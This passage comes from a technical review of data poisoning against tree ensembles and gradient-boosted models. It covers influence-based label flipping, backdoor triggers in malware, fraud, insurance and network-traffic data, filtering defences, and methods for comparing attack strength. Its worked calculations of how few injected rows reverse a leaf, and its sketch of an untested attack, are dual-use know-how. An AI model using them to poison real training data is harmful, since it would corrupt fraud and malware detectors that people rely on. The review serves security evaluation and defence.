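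LeafRefit, which recomputes the leaf values exactly but keeps the splits fixed, ranked highest, but it was too slow to run on any but the 13 smaller data sets. On Dry Bean, preparing it and scoring one input took about 37 hours, compared with one second for BoostIn.

LeafInfluence also ranked highly, as did TREX and TreeSim, two fast methods that measure how similarly the trees process two rows. TreeSim looks at the leaves the two rows share and gives more weight to small leaves. Its success fits the calculation above, in which the row's own gradient drops out and only the shared leaves matter. BoostIn ranked lower than these methods, but on average it raised the loss about as much as LeafInfluence and TreeSim did.

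Brophy and colleagues compare the methods by rank and plot the effect sizes, but don't give them in a table. They also measure loss, which can rise a lot without changing the predicted class. Their experiment shows which methods find harmful rows for a given input, but it doesn't give an attack success rate.

### Flipping labels to lower performance overall

The second experiment was an untargeted attack. Brophy and colleagues set aside 10% of the test rows and summed each training row's influence on them. They then flipped the labels of the most helpful training rows in steps of 5% of the training set, up to 50%, retraining after each step. For data with more than two classes they drew the new labels at random, and for regression data they drew new target values at random. They measured the damage on the other 90% of the test rows, which they had not used to choose the training rows to change.

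BoostIn raised the loss more than any other method, and Brophy and colleagues suggest that it may be an effective tool for untargeted poisoning. When they measured damage by accuracy or by AUC (the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one), TreeSim did as much damage as BoostIn. Every method did more damage than choosing rows at random.

In a parallel experiment, Brophy and colleagues deleted the influential rows instead of flipping their labels. Deleting the rows chosen by BoostIn raised the loss 2.2 times as much as deleting random rows, and deleting those chosen by LeafInfSP, a simplified version of LeafInfluence, raised it 1.7 times as much. The text gives no such comparison with random flips, and the deletion figures can't substitute for one because a deletion leaves no wrong label behind. LeafInfSP, for example, did noticeably worse with flips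 than with deletions.

Most of the budgets were also unrealistically large. The main rankings average over budgets from 5% to 50%, and only the first two fall within the 10% that Calzavara and colleagues regard as the limit for a realistic attack. With two classes, flipping a random half of the labels already removes all the information in them, so choosing the rows more carefully can do little more damage. Results for 5% and 10% alone would be more useful for judging a real attack.

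Brophy and colleagues ranked the rows once, on the clean model, by the effect of removing them. An attacker could probably strengthen the attack by ranking rows by the estimated effect of a flip and updating the ranking as the model changes. In a smaller test on single inputs, Brophy and colleagues removed one row at a time and compared a fixed ranking with one recalculated after every removal. Recalculating increased the damage for every method except random choice.

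The same test suggests that brute-force greedy search may not find the most harmful set of flips for boosted trees, even though it takes the most computation. Leave-one-out picks poor groups of rows, as described earlier, and both BoostIn and LeafRefit overtook it even with recalculation. An attack scored on hundreds of inputs might be less affected, because accidental changes in the tree structure that hurt one input may help another.

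### Gaps in the work on boosted trees

Recent experiments on boosted trees have mostly used simpler attacks, such as the random label flips in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* and the recycled files in the study by Kozák and Jureček. Timber searches for the most harmful flips against forests, but there still appears to be no attack that does this for boosted models.

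An experimenter could build a first version from existing methods by using BoostIn to shortlist 100 rows, retraining the model once for each, and keeping the ten most harmful flips before making a new shortlist. At the retraining speed measured on Spambase, a 10% budget would take roughly an hour without parallel processing. The test would need a separate scoring set and random flips in the same classes for comparison. It would also show whether retraining improves on BoostIn's ranking alone, which might work just as well.

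Attacks that change features have received even less attention. According to Calzavara and colleagues, researchers had tested tree ensembles only with general-purpose versions of these attacks, which don't exploit how trees choose their splits. The risk is therefore poorly measured in systems such as bank fraud detection, where the attacker can't edit labels directly.

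## Attacks aimed at chosen records or at inputs with a trigger

An untargeted attack has to change the predictions for a large share of future inputs, so it has to change many leaves. A targeted attack can succeed by changing far fewer, because each input reaches only one leaf in each tree.

### Why one target needs little data

The number of rows an attacker needs depends mostly on how many genuine rows resemble the target, and much less on the size of the training set. In the earlier example of 1,000 training rows in 50 leaves, an attacker could reverse a leaf of 20 rows by flipping 11 labels or injecting 21 rows. If the training set had 100,000 rows and the leaf around the target still held 20, 21 injected rows would still reverse it, but they would make up 0.02% of the data instead of 2.1%.

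Near-copies of the target work better than rows that merely share its leaf, because a tree can separate them from their neighbours. Suppose the first trees in a boosted model give a piece of malware a 95% probability of being malicious, and the training set holds 22 near-copies of it labelled harmless. Each copy has a gradient of 0.95 and a second derivative of 0.0475. The second derivatives sum to 1.045, just above XGBoost's default minimum of 1, so the next tree can give the copies their own leaf. With λ = 1, its value is

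$$w=-\frac{22\times0.95}{1.045+1}\approx-10.2.$$

At a learning rate of 0.3, this lowers the malware's score from 2.94 to −0.12 and its predicted probability of being malware from 95% to 47%, so a single tree changes the predicted class. The step is large because the denominator is small.

Five copies would be too few to form a leaf at that stage. They could form one in the first tree, when the probability is still near 0.5, but they would compete for splits with patterns that involve thousands of rows. Whether five copies are enough therefore depends on the rows around the target. An attacker who can only relabel existing rows could choose which ones to relabel using the single-input influence estimates that Brophy and colleagues tested.

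### A record, a group or a trigger

The target determines what the attacker must do after training and how an experimenter should test the attack.

| Target | Inputs that should get the wrong label | What the attacker does after training | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single record | One file, payment or customer | Submits the record unchanged, or waits for someone else to | That record |
| Class or subgroup | All inputs of one class, or all with certain features in common | Nothing further | New members of the group |
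| Trigger | Any input that carries the pattern | Adds the pattern to an input | Inputs that the clean model gets right, with the pattern added |

Attacking a subgroup usually takes more injected rows than attacking a single record because the subgroup's members reach different leaves. If they spread over ten leaves like the one above, the attacker needs about 210 rows instead of 21. Attacking a whole class takes even more rows and lowers that class's recall, so ordinary monitoring is likely to reveal the attack.

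In tabular data, a subgroup and a trigger can be hard to tell apart. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, give the example of an attack on an insurer in which the pattern is a combination of city, gender and disease. An applicant can't easily fake these, so the attacker has to choose in advance which people will benefit. The attack also changes the predictions for every other customer who fits the pattern.

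### Files that antivirus engines mislabel

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that target single files by exploiting a difference between two kinds of malware detector. Antivirus engines often look for specific byte patterns, while machine-learning detectors summarise much larger parts of a file. A small change can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely altering the features a machine-learning detector uses. If a developer takes training labels from antivirus engines, the altered copies enter the training set with almost the same features as the original file but the opposite label.

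The label spoofing that Lan and colleagues demonstrated only makes harmless apps look malicious. The attack by Yang and colleagues is meant to do the reverse as well, and it doesn't require a part of the file that the victim's detector ignores.

The researchers picked 30 malicious and 30 harmless Windows programs at random, and the clean detectors classified all 60 correctly. For each target, they added 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 altered copies to a training set of about 169,000 files. They then retrained eight detectors and tested them on the unaltered targets. The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 antivirus engines. With the 13 engines, a file counted as harmless only if all of them accepted it.

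The table gives the share of the 60 targets that each attack got misclassified. The first figure in each pair is for labels from Defender and the second for labels from the 13 engines.

| Copies per target | Rate per target | Overall rate | Average of eight detectors | EMBER-style detector | PE-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.6%, 56.3% | 100%, 76.7% | 46.7%, 38.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.8%, 70.4% | 96.7%, 81.7% | 90.0%, 68.3% |
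| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.6%, 82.1% | 98.3%, 88.3% | 100%, 85.0% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.8%, 83.3% | 100%, 90.0% | 100%, 85.0% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.9%, 92.1% | 100%, 93.3% | 100%, 90.0% |

The paper's headline result is 92.08% success with poison making up 0.06% of the training set per target. The models were trained on the poison for all 60 targets together, which was 3.7% of the training set. (The number of copies implies slightly less, about 6,000 of 175,000 files, or 3.4%.) An attacker targeting one file would need only the 0.06% if the poison for the other 59 doesn't contribute to the result.

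A separate experiment poisoned one file at a time, but it tested only two files, the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 copies, all eight detectors misclassified each file under both sources of labels. With five copies, between four and six of the eight did.

Of the eight detectors, the EMBER-style detector and PE-Miner are the most likely to be tree models, because they use tables of features computed from each file. The other six are neural networks that read bytes, instructions, program graphs or images. Yang and colleagues mention LightGBM among the models that others have trained on EMBER's features, but they don't name the classifier they used in either detector. They also describe training all eight for up to 100 "epochs", a term that usually refers to neural networks. The two columns are therefore at most weak evidence of how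 boosted trees would respond.

Five copies were enough to make the EMBER-style detector, which may be a tree model, misclassify at least three quarters of the targets. PE-Miner misclassified fewer than half of the targets with five copies, and 90% with ten copies and Defender's labels.

Small differences in these results may be noise. Each target accounts for 1.7 percentage points, and retraining a detector can change the outcome for many targets at once. One neural network, MalConv2, misclassified 96.7% of the targets with 25 copies per target but only 70.0% with 50.

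Clean performance hardly changed. The EMBER-style detector's F1 score was 99.17% on clean data and averaged 99.14% across the five rates with labels from the 13 engines. With 60 targets and a test set of about 48,000 files, an attack could succeed on every target without visibly affecting that score.

The evidence that real labels would change is much stronger for harmless programs than for malware. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered files of each kind to VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 engines. The average number of engines that flagged the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the ten or so that dataset builders commonly require for a malicious label. For the malware, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so most of those files would probably have kept their correct label. The main experiment's success against malware therefore depends on its smaller set of engines.

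Six existing defences did little to stop the attack. With labels from the 13 engines, the EMBER-style detector misclassified 93% of the targets without a defence, and between 83% and 90% with one. Five of the defences removed the 5% of files in each class that they ranked as most suspicious. The poisoned files made up less than 5%, so a filter that ranked them as most suspicious would have removed them all.

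Yang and colleagues suggest limiting how many near-identical files can enter the training set. A limit of five per group would reduce the attack to the setting in the first row of the table, where average success was 56% to 65%. But the EMBER-style detector would still misclassify 77% to 100% of the targets.

### How trees learn a trigger

A trigger is easiest for a tree to learn when its combination of feature values is rare in genuine data. Suppose 2% of 10,000 payments have one unusual value and 2% have another, independently. About four payments would have both. If an attacker adds 100 payments with both values, all labelled legitimate, at least 100 of the about 104 payments with the combination have that label. A tree can isolate these payments with one split on each feature.

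Clean accuracy barely changes because very few genuine payments reach that leaf. Even if the model misclassified all of them, it would make only four more errors in 10,000 payments. The attacker can send any fraudulent payment to the same leaf by adding the two values to it.

When the attacker later uses the trigger, it also has to outweigh the other features, which still point to fraud. How easily the model learns this depends on where the poisoned rows come from. If they are frauds relabelled as legitimate, the model may give them a 95% probability of fraud based on their other features, so each has a gradient of 0.95. Splitting on the trigger then removes a large error, and the trees keep adding to the trigger's effect until it outweighs the signs of fraud.

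In a clean-label attack, the poisoned rows really are legitimate. The model may already give them only a 5% probability of fraud, so each has a gradient of 0.05, compared with 0.95 for a row labeled legitimate that the model gives a 95% probability of fraud. Splitting on the trigger therefore removes very little error. The attack is more likely to work if the trigger uses features that the trees already split on to separate the classes.

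### A trigger made on a different model

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested triggers that can combine numerical and categorical features on five public data sets and four models. The attack changes the features of randomly chosen training rows and gives those rows the label the attacker wants. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the models in most cases gave that label to more than 90% of inputs with the trigger.

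XGBoost was the only tree model of the four. CatBack optimises its trigger using gradients, which a tree can't supply, so Tajalli and colleagues optimised the trigger on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned data. The table gives the attack success rate on XGBoost. Its last two columns are for a simpler trigger of random valid values and for an attacker who has only a tenth of the data.

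| Data set | 1% poisoned, label 0 | 2% poisoned, label 1 | Random values, 2%, label 1 | Attacker with a tenth of the data, 2%, label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.98% | 95.4% |
| Bank Marketing | 93.6% | 97.3% | 99.7% | 82.7% |
| Covertype | 99.98% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Credit card fraud | 99.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Higgs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

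Optimising the trigger gave no advantage against XGBoost. Random values did as well on three data sets and slightly better on Adult income and Bank Marketing. On TabNet itself, the optimised trigger succeeded 97.1% of the time on Adult income, compared with 53.0% for random values. XGBoost seems to learn almost any consistent pattern that comes with false labels, so a high success rate against it is weak evidence that a trigger is well designed.

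An earlier attack called Tabdoor, which uses only numerical features, had a success rate of 18.6% on Adult income with XGBoost but 99% or more on the other four data sets.

The choice of label made little difference to XGBoost. At the 1% rate, the largest gap between two labels was on Bank Marketing, at 93.6% versus 95.2%. Bank Marketing is also the smallest data set, with 11,162 rows, and the one where having only a tenth of the data weakened attacks the most.

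The credit card result for label 0 is weak evidence of how well the attack works, because about 99.8% of the transactions are legitimate (label 0). Tajalli and colleagues define success as the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label, and they count inputs that already had that label. If the test included legitimate transactions in their usual proportion, a clean model would also have scored about 99.8%.

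The result for label 1 (fraud) is much stronger evidence, but the poisoning budget was large relative to that class. Only about 0.2% of the transactions are fraudulent, so at a 1% poisoning rate there are roughly five poisoned rows for every genuine fraud, and most of the training rows labeled as fraud carry the trigger.

XGBoost's accuracy on clean inputs stayed almost the same. At the 1% rate it fell from 85.2% to 85.1% on Adult income and from 85.3% to 84.7% on Bank Marketing, where random variation could explain the drop. On the credit card data, accuracy was 99.96%, but a model that never flagged fraud would score about 99.8%.

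Tajalli and colleagues also looked for the poisoned rows with two standard outlier detection methods that don't depend on the model. On Adult income, one method found none of the 520 poisoned rows. The other found 94, but it also flagged more than half of the clean rows (14,204). The poisoned rows weren't unusual enough individually to stand out, even though they shared a pattern that the trees could learn.

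### An insurance model that resisted

Kühlem and colleagues compared LightGBM with neural networks on two insurance tasks and got nearly opposite results. The first task was to predict how much a health insurance customer would claim. This is regression rather than classification, but LightGBM builds its trees the same way. The attackers added records that combined a chosen pattern, such as a particular city, disease and job, with a falsely low claim.

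One added record among about 11,000 roughly halved the prediction for that record, and the effect was somewhat larger on the neural network. In another version, the attackers added records that shared a pattern but varied in their other features. A few of these were enough to lower the predictions for new customers who fit the pattern. Neither version noticeably changed the average error on the test set.

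One record had this effect even though every leaf in the LightGBM model had to hold at least 27 records. In this kind of regression, a leaf's value is the average remaining error of its records. At the model's learning rate of 0.225, a false record in a leaf of 27 can close about 0.8% of the remaining gap between its prediction and its false target value in each tree that includes it. Each tree used about 69% of the records. The paper lists both 129 and 469 as the number of trees. In the best case for the attacker, the record would close 52% of the original gap over 129 trees, or 93% over 469.

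The attacks mostly failed on the second task, detecting fraudulent vehicle insurance claims. The training set had 12,335 claims, about 6% of them fraudulent. The attackers added claims with a chosen pattern and labelled them legitimate. In most cases, they had to add more than 200 identical copies of a claim before the model stopped flagging even that exact claim. When the attackers varied the features outside the pattern, no attack worked against LightGBM, even with 1,000 added claims. One attack affected the neural network, but not reliably.

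The most successful of the three patterns included a make of car that appears only three times in the training set. Changing the make sharply reduced the effect, which is consistent with the idea that a rare value makes a pattern easier to isolate.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the tasks. The health data have fewer features, some of them influential and with rare values. The fraud models are simpler, and the researchers tuned them to catch as many frauds as possible. LightGBM's settings support the last two explanations:

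- Every leaf had to hold at least 170 claims, and each tree used only about 36% of the training set. The attacker would need about 470 copies to fill a leaf without any genuine claims.
- Each fraud counted about 60 times as much as a legitimate claim. Two hundred added claims labelled legitimate therefore carried about as much weight as three frauds.

The class weighting protected the model only against attempts to pass fraudulent claims off as legitimate. It would have helped an attacker who wanted legitimate claims flagged as fraud. The weighting also caused many false alarms. The clean model flagged 47% of test claims, and only 12% of those were fraudulent.

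The researchers then tested whether more complex models were easier to attack. Raising the limit on leaves per tree from 52 to 100 or 150 made no notable difference, because the minimum leaf size already kept trees below 52 leaves. After the researchers added synthetic frauds, the training set had roughly 15,000 claims, of which each tree used about 5,500. Each leaf had to hold at least 170 claims, so a tree could have no more than about 33 leaves.

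A fourth model allowed up to 500 leaves, had more trees and needed only 20 claims per leaf. It still performed well on clean data but was much easier to attack. Because several settings changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each one mattered. In the health model, reducing the leaf limit from 41 to 25 and then to 10 made the attack less effective but also somewhat worsened performance on clean data.

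### Network traffic with correct labels

Unlike the attackers in CatBack and the insurance study, the attacker in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) can't choose the labels of the poisoned rows. The attacker can only add connections to ordinary traffic, which keeps its benign label, and wants the model to classify malicious traffic as benign when it contains the same connections.

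Most of the experiments used CTU-13, a set of traffic recordings from a university network. They include traffic from the Neris botnet, a group of infected computers under an attacker's control. Each row of the data summarises the connections of one computer and port over 30 seconds. On clean data, the gradient-boosted model had an F1 score of 0.959.

The model classified up to 70% of malicious test rows with the trigger as benign when 0.1% of the training rows were poisoned, and up to 95% when 1% were poisoned. These results are for the best method of choosing the trigger's features, which picked those that best separated the classes in the attacker's own small data set. Features chosen at random gave inconsistent and generally worse results. This fits the gradient argument that, when the labels are correct, the trees can reduce their error only slightly by learning the trigger, so the choice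 of features matters.

The attacker didn't need access to the victim's model. A method that estimated each feature's importance by querying the model did no better on average than one that used the attacker's own data.

The boosted trees were easier to attack than the neural network on this task. Attacks on the trees succeeded more than 80% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.5% or more, including with two versions of the trigger designed to be less conspicuous. In the insurance study, boosted trees and neural networks were about equally vulnerable on health claims, but the trees were harder to attack on fraud, so the type of model alone doesn't predict how vulnerable a classifier is.

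The average change in F1 on clean traffic was less than 0.037, which is small next to the attack's success.

### Removing the rows that carry a trigger

In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) later tested a way to clean the training data without a set of verified examples, which security companies may struggle to obtain. Checking software files takes expert analysts, while crowd workers can check images or text, as Severi (2024) points out in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*.

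The method relies on rows with the same trigger resembling one another in the features that matter most. It groups the benign-labelled rows by those features and assumes that the largest group is clean. It trains a model on that group and all the malicious-labelled rows, then measures the model's error on each remaining group. It adds the groups with the lowest error to the training set, retrains the model, and repeats the process until the set contains 80% of the groups.

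The defender can then discard the remaining groups (filtering) or keep their rows but replace the values of the most important features with values from accepted rows (patching). Severi and colleagues tested both treatments on gradient-boosted trees for CTU-13 and on LightGBM for EMBER. The table gives the attack success rate before and after each treatment, and the F1 score on clean data after filtering.

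| Data set | Poisoning rate | No defence | Filtering | Patching | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| CTU-13 | 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 94.8% |
| CTU-13 | 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 95.4% |
| CTU-13 | 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 87.1% |
| CTU-13 | 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 96.5% |
| EMBER | 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 98.2% |
| EMBER | 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% | 98.2% |
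| EMBER | 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% | 98.2% |
| EMBER | 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | not reported | 98.2% |

With no defence and a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks succeeded 88.5% of the time on network traffic and 34.3% of the time on malware. The two attacks used different triggers, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

Filtering removed most of the attack on both data sets, but on CTU-13 it sometimes removed useful clean rows too. The clean model in the 2023 study had an F1 of about 96%. After filtering, F1 was 86% to 87% at two of the five poisoning rates and about 95% or higher at the others. The drop doesn't track the poisoning rate, so it probably depends on which clean groups the method discarded. A company that filtered its data when there was no attack could lose useful rows too.

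On EMBER, the high attack success remaining after filtering at the 2% rate may be due to chance, since each figure averages only two runs for each of two attacks. Filtering worked better there with a different rule, which selects groups for removal based on how sharply the model's error on a group falls once that group joins the training set. With this rule, the remaining attack success was between 5.6% and 7.0% at all four rates.

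Patching worked reasonably well on network traffic but failed on malware, where it sometimes made the attack more effective. The attack's success rate rose from 59.4% to 68.2% at a 2% poisoning rate, and that of a stealthier version rose from 3.9% to 19.9% at a 0.5% poisoning rate. This is possibly because the accepted rows include the malicious ones. If patching copies values from them into rows labelled benign, the model learns to treat signs of malware as benign.

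The method also checks only the rows labelled benign, on the assumption that the attacker poisons no others. It would therefore miss a trigger planted in rows labelled malicious, as in CatBack's attack on the fraud label. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could give up some success to make the poisoned rows harder to group, but they didn't test such an attack.

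## Comparing attacks at equal cost

An attack that corrupts 10% of a training set will usually do more damage than one that corrupts 1%, even if its method is worse. A fair comparison measures how much damage each attack does with the same amount of corrupted data, or how much corrupted data each needs to do the same damage. A security evaluation curve shows both by plotting a model's performance against the strength of the attack, which for poisoning means the number of corrupted rows or the poisoning rate.

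Biggio and Roli use two hypothetical classifiers to show why a comparison needs the whole curve of accuracy against attack strength. One classifier is more accurate when nobody attacks it, but its accuracy falls faster as the attack gets stronger. Someone who looked only at the results without an attack would choose the less secure model.

### Drawing the curve and reading it

To draw the curve, the experimenter picks several budgets, corrupts the training set at each, retrains the model from scratch and tests it on clean data. The plot should show the average and spread of the results across repeated runs at each budget, and include the clean model at a budget of zero. All attacks on the plot need to use the same denominator for the poisoning rate.

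If *A*(*b*) is the accuracy after an attack with *b* corrupted rows, the damage is *D*(*b*) = *A*(0) − *A*(*b*). Three numbers describe most of what the curve shows:

- the damage at a fixed budget, *D*(*b*);
- the smallest budget for a fixed damage *d*, which is the lowest *b* at which *D*(*b*) reaches *d*;
- the marginal damage per added example, [*D*(*b*<sub>2</sub>) − *D*(*b*<sub>1</sub>)] / (*b*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>), which is the extra damage between two budgets divided by the extra rows.

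Take an invented case with 10,000 training rows.

| Attack | Flipped labels | Accuracy lost | Marginal damage per 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 (5%) | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| Random | 1,000 (10%) | 7 points | 0.8 points |
| Optimised | 100 (1%) | 2 points | 2 points |
| Optimised | 200 (2%) | 6 points | 4 points |

The two attacks have no budget in common and no level of damage in common, so the comparison needs interpolation. Drawing a straight line between neighbouring measurements gives the budget for a 5-point loss:

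$$\text{random: } 5\%+\frac{5-3}{7-3}\times5\%=7.5\%,\qquad \text{optimised: } 1\%+\frac{5-2}{6-2}\times1\%=1.75\%.$$

Random flipping needs 4.3 times the budget of optimised flipping, or 750 flips instead of 175. For a 3-point loss, the factor is 4. At a fixed budget of 2%, random flips would cause a loss of about 1.2 points and optimised flips cause a loss of 6, so the optimised attack does five times the damage. Anyone who calls one attack "five times as effective" should therefore state whether they held the budget or the loss fixed.

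Interpolation also makes the result look more exact than it is. If more flips never reduce the damage, the measurements place the 5-point loss between 5% and 10% for random flips and between 1% and 2% for optimised ones, so the true factor could be anything from 2.5 to 10. Extra measurements near 7.5% and 1.75% would narrow that range. If random variation could make each curve half a point too high or too low, the interpolated factor would range from 3.7 to 5.0.

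Neither attack reaches an 8-point loss in this example, so the correct entries are "more than 10%" and "more than 2%", with no ratio. Extending the lines to an 8-point loss would be a guess, because damage from label flips can rise slowly and then quickly, as in the earlier leaf calculations.

The marginal damage helps a defender who can reduce the number of corrupted rows but not eliminate them. Here, limiting the optimised attacker to 100 flips instead of 200 would prevent four of the six points of damage.

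### What a random control can change

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint without peer review, reports the equal-size random control that the published Timber comparison leaves out. It tested random forests of 100 trees, each at most ten levels deep, on MNIST, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and news articles (AG News). One attack flipped 10% of the labels at random. The other gave wrong labels to examples that a surrogate model classified with high confidence. The preprint calls the second attack "targeted", but the attack was meant to lower overall accuracy.

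| Data set | Clean accuracy | Loss from random flips | Loss from selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.29% | 0.21 points | 3.90 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.06% | 0.21 points | 4.10 points |
| AG News | 76.81% | 0.52 points | 13.68 points |

The selected flips did 19 to 26 times as much damage as the random ones. These ratios are sensitive to small errors because the losses from random flips are so small. If the true loss from random flips on MNIST were 0.42 points instead of 0.21, the ratio would halve, but the difference between the attacks would barely change. With only three runs per result, the difference is the better number to quote. The ratios also don't show how many random flips would do as much damage as the selected ones. They show only that random flips would need a rate above 10% to match the 3.90-point loss on MNIST.

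Some of the gap may come from how the wrong labels were chosen. If most of the selected examples received the same wrong label, they would have had an advantage over scattered flips, as with the pair noise described earlier. A stricter control would pick examples at random and assign wrong labels by the same rule used for the selected examples.

The control also changes which model looks safest. On AG News, random flips cost logistic regression 8.01 points, a linear support vector machine 7.63 and the forest 0.52. With selected flips, the losses were 7.56, 9.61 and 13.68, so the forest went from the most robust of the three to the least. (The accuracies printed for the two linear models under random flips imply losses up to 0.9 points larger, which wouldn't alter that order.)

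*Pick Your Poison* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, warning that testing defences only against randomly selected poison can drastically underestimate how vulnerable a model is. It also counts computing time as part of an attack's cost, and reports about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark. Computing time matters for tree ensembles too. On Musk2, the entropy attack did less damage than Timber with the same number of flips, but it took seconds instead of more than an hour, so an attacker short of time might reasonably choose it.

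### Accuracy loss and attack success have different units

Accuracy loss is calculated over all test records and attack success rate over only the targeted inputs, so an attack can score high on one and near zero on the other.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer trained the same random forest with 5% random label flips and, separately, with a 5% backdoor whose trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of an image. The flips lowered accuracy by less than a point on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The backdoor did not lower accuracy on either, yet the forest gave the attacker's label to 100% of the MNIST images with the trigger and 99.2% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. Khan and Abusaqer consider the backdoor more dangerous for security. That is a reasonable judgement about which errors matter, but it is not based on a common scale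 for the two attacks. The attackers also had different powers, since the backdoor attacker had to alter images as well as labels and then add the square to later inputs.

A second hypothetical case shows how much the ranking depends on the value of each error. A bank tests its fraud filter on 2,000 records, and an attacker has chosen 20 of them.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 random flips | 12 additional errors, anywhere in the 2,000 |
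| 50 aimed injections | 14 of the 20 chosen records misclassified |
| 50 random injections | 1 of the 20 chosen records misclassified |

The random flips lower accuracy by 0.6 points, and the aimed injections lower it by 0.7 points if they change nothing else. The two attacks therefore have almost the same effect on overall accuracy. But the random flips' 12 errors, if spread evenly over the 2,000 records, would put an average of only 0.12 errors among the chosen 20.

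If every error costs the bank €50, the flips cost it €600 and the aimed injections €700. But if the 20 chosen records are payments of €10,000 each, the aimed injections cost €140,000, because they get 14 of those payments past the filter, 13 more than random injections do. The flips only make the filter slightly worse, and the attacker can't control where it fails. A report should state each gain in its own units and add them up only if it also states what each kind of error is worth.

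### How certain is 14 out of 20?

Twenty targets are few, so the success rate of 70% needs an interval. The Wilson interval works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when the sample is small or the rate is near 0% or 100%. For *k* successes among *n* targets, with *p̂* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

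For 14 of 20 targets, this gives an interval of 48% to 85%, and for 1 of 20 it gives 1% to 24%. The usual formula would put the lower end for 1 of 20 at −5%, which is impossible. With about 80 targets, the interval around 70% would narrow to roughly ten points on either side.

The difference between the aimed and random injections is clear even with 20 targets, because both attacks were tested on the same records. If the one record that random injections changed is among the 14 that the aimed attack changed, then the aimed attack succeeded on 13 records where random injections failed, and the reverse never happened. If it isn't, the aimed attack alone succeeded on 14 records and random injections alone succeeded on one. Either result would have a probability below one in 1,000 if the two attacks were equally effective and the records independent.

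The formula assumes that the 20 outcomes are independent, but they all come from a single retrained model, so they may be correlated. Repeating the attack with five random seeds helps, but the experimenter shouldn't enter the results into the formula as 70 successes out of 100, because that would narrow the interval to 60–78% even though the results still cover only 20 different records. It is safer to average the five results for each target and then calculate the spread across targets.

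The 12 additional errors need the same scrutiny. They might be the net result of 26 records becoming wrong and 14 becoming right. The standard error of the difference is then about √(26 + 14), or 6.3 errors, and the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 24. If 12 records became wrong and none became right, the evidence of harm would be much stronger. Reporting both counts takes no extra work and lets readers distinguish these cases.

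### Keeping everything else the same

Experiments that compare attacks should give the attackers equal access and knowledge. Biggio and Roli describe a case from evasion research in which an attack suited to linear models was used against a nonlinear one. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov found that this attack, their strongest, fooled a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files only 0.025% of the time, and they suspected that nonlinear models were inherently harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues then built an attack that followed the nonlinear model's own gradient, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable. A poisoning attack made for neural networks could likewise fail against XGBoost without showing that XGBoost is secure.

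As with label flips, the random control for a targeted attack should have the same size and restrictions as the attack, so that only the aim differs. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* applies this idea to evasion. It defines the "gap" as the success rate of an optimised change minus that of random noise with the same maximum size. In the invented case above, the gap would be 65 percentage points (70% − 5%). The paper also follows the earlier rule about targets by measuring evasion only on rows that the victim had classified correctly.

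Backdoor experiments need one more control, because a trigger may change a prediction without any poisoning. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses one trigger that sets features ten standard deviations above their mean. Its poisoning rates start at zero, so the unpoisoned model is also tested on the triggered inputs. Subtracting the attack's success rate at zero poisoning from its success rate at each higher level gives the effect of the poisoning itself.

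Studies should report clean accuracy alongside every attack success rate. A model that labels every payment legitimate would give the attacker a 100% success rate by letting every fraudulent payment through, but the bank would notice at once.

Paired seeds matter most when training is unstable. In the same study, with 20% of the labels flipped, TabICL averaged 88.2% accuracy over five runs with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about nine points either way. TabPFN-2.5, another tabular foundation model, averaged 98.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A single run of each model could have shown a gap much larger or smaller than the 10.7-point difference between these averages.

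### Easy targets and hard targets

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, first posted in 2025 and revised in September 2026. They attacked a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, which slightly alters training images so that learning from them pushes the network towards assigning the target to a chosen wrong class. They targeted 100 images of planes and tried all nine wrong classes for each. They repeated each attack eight times, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

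The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but few pairs of image and wrong class had a success rate close to that. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the pairs, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

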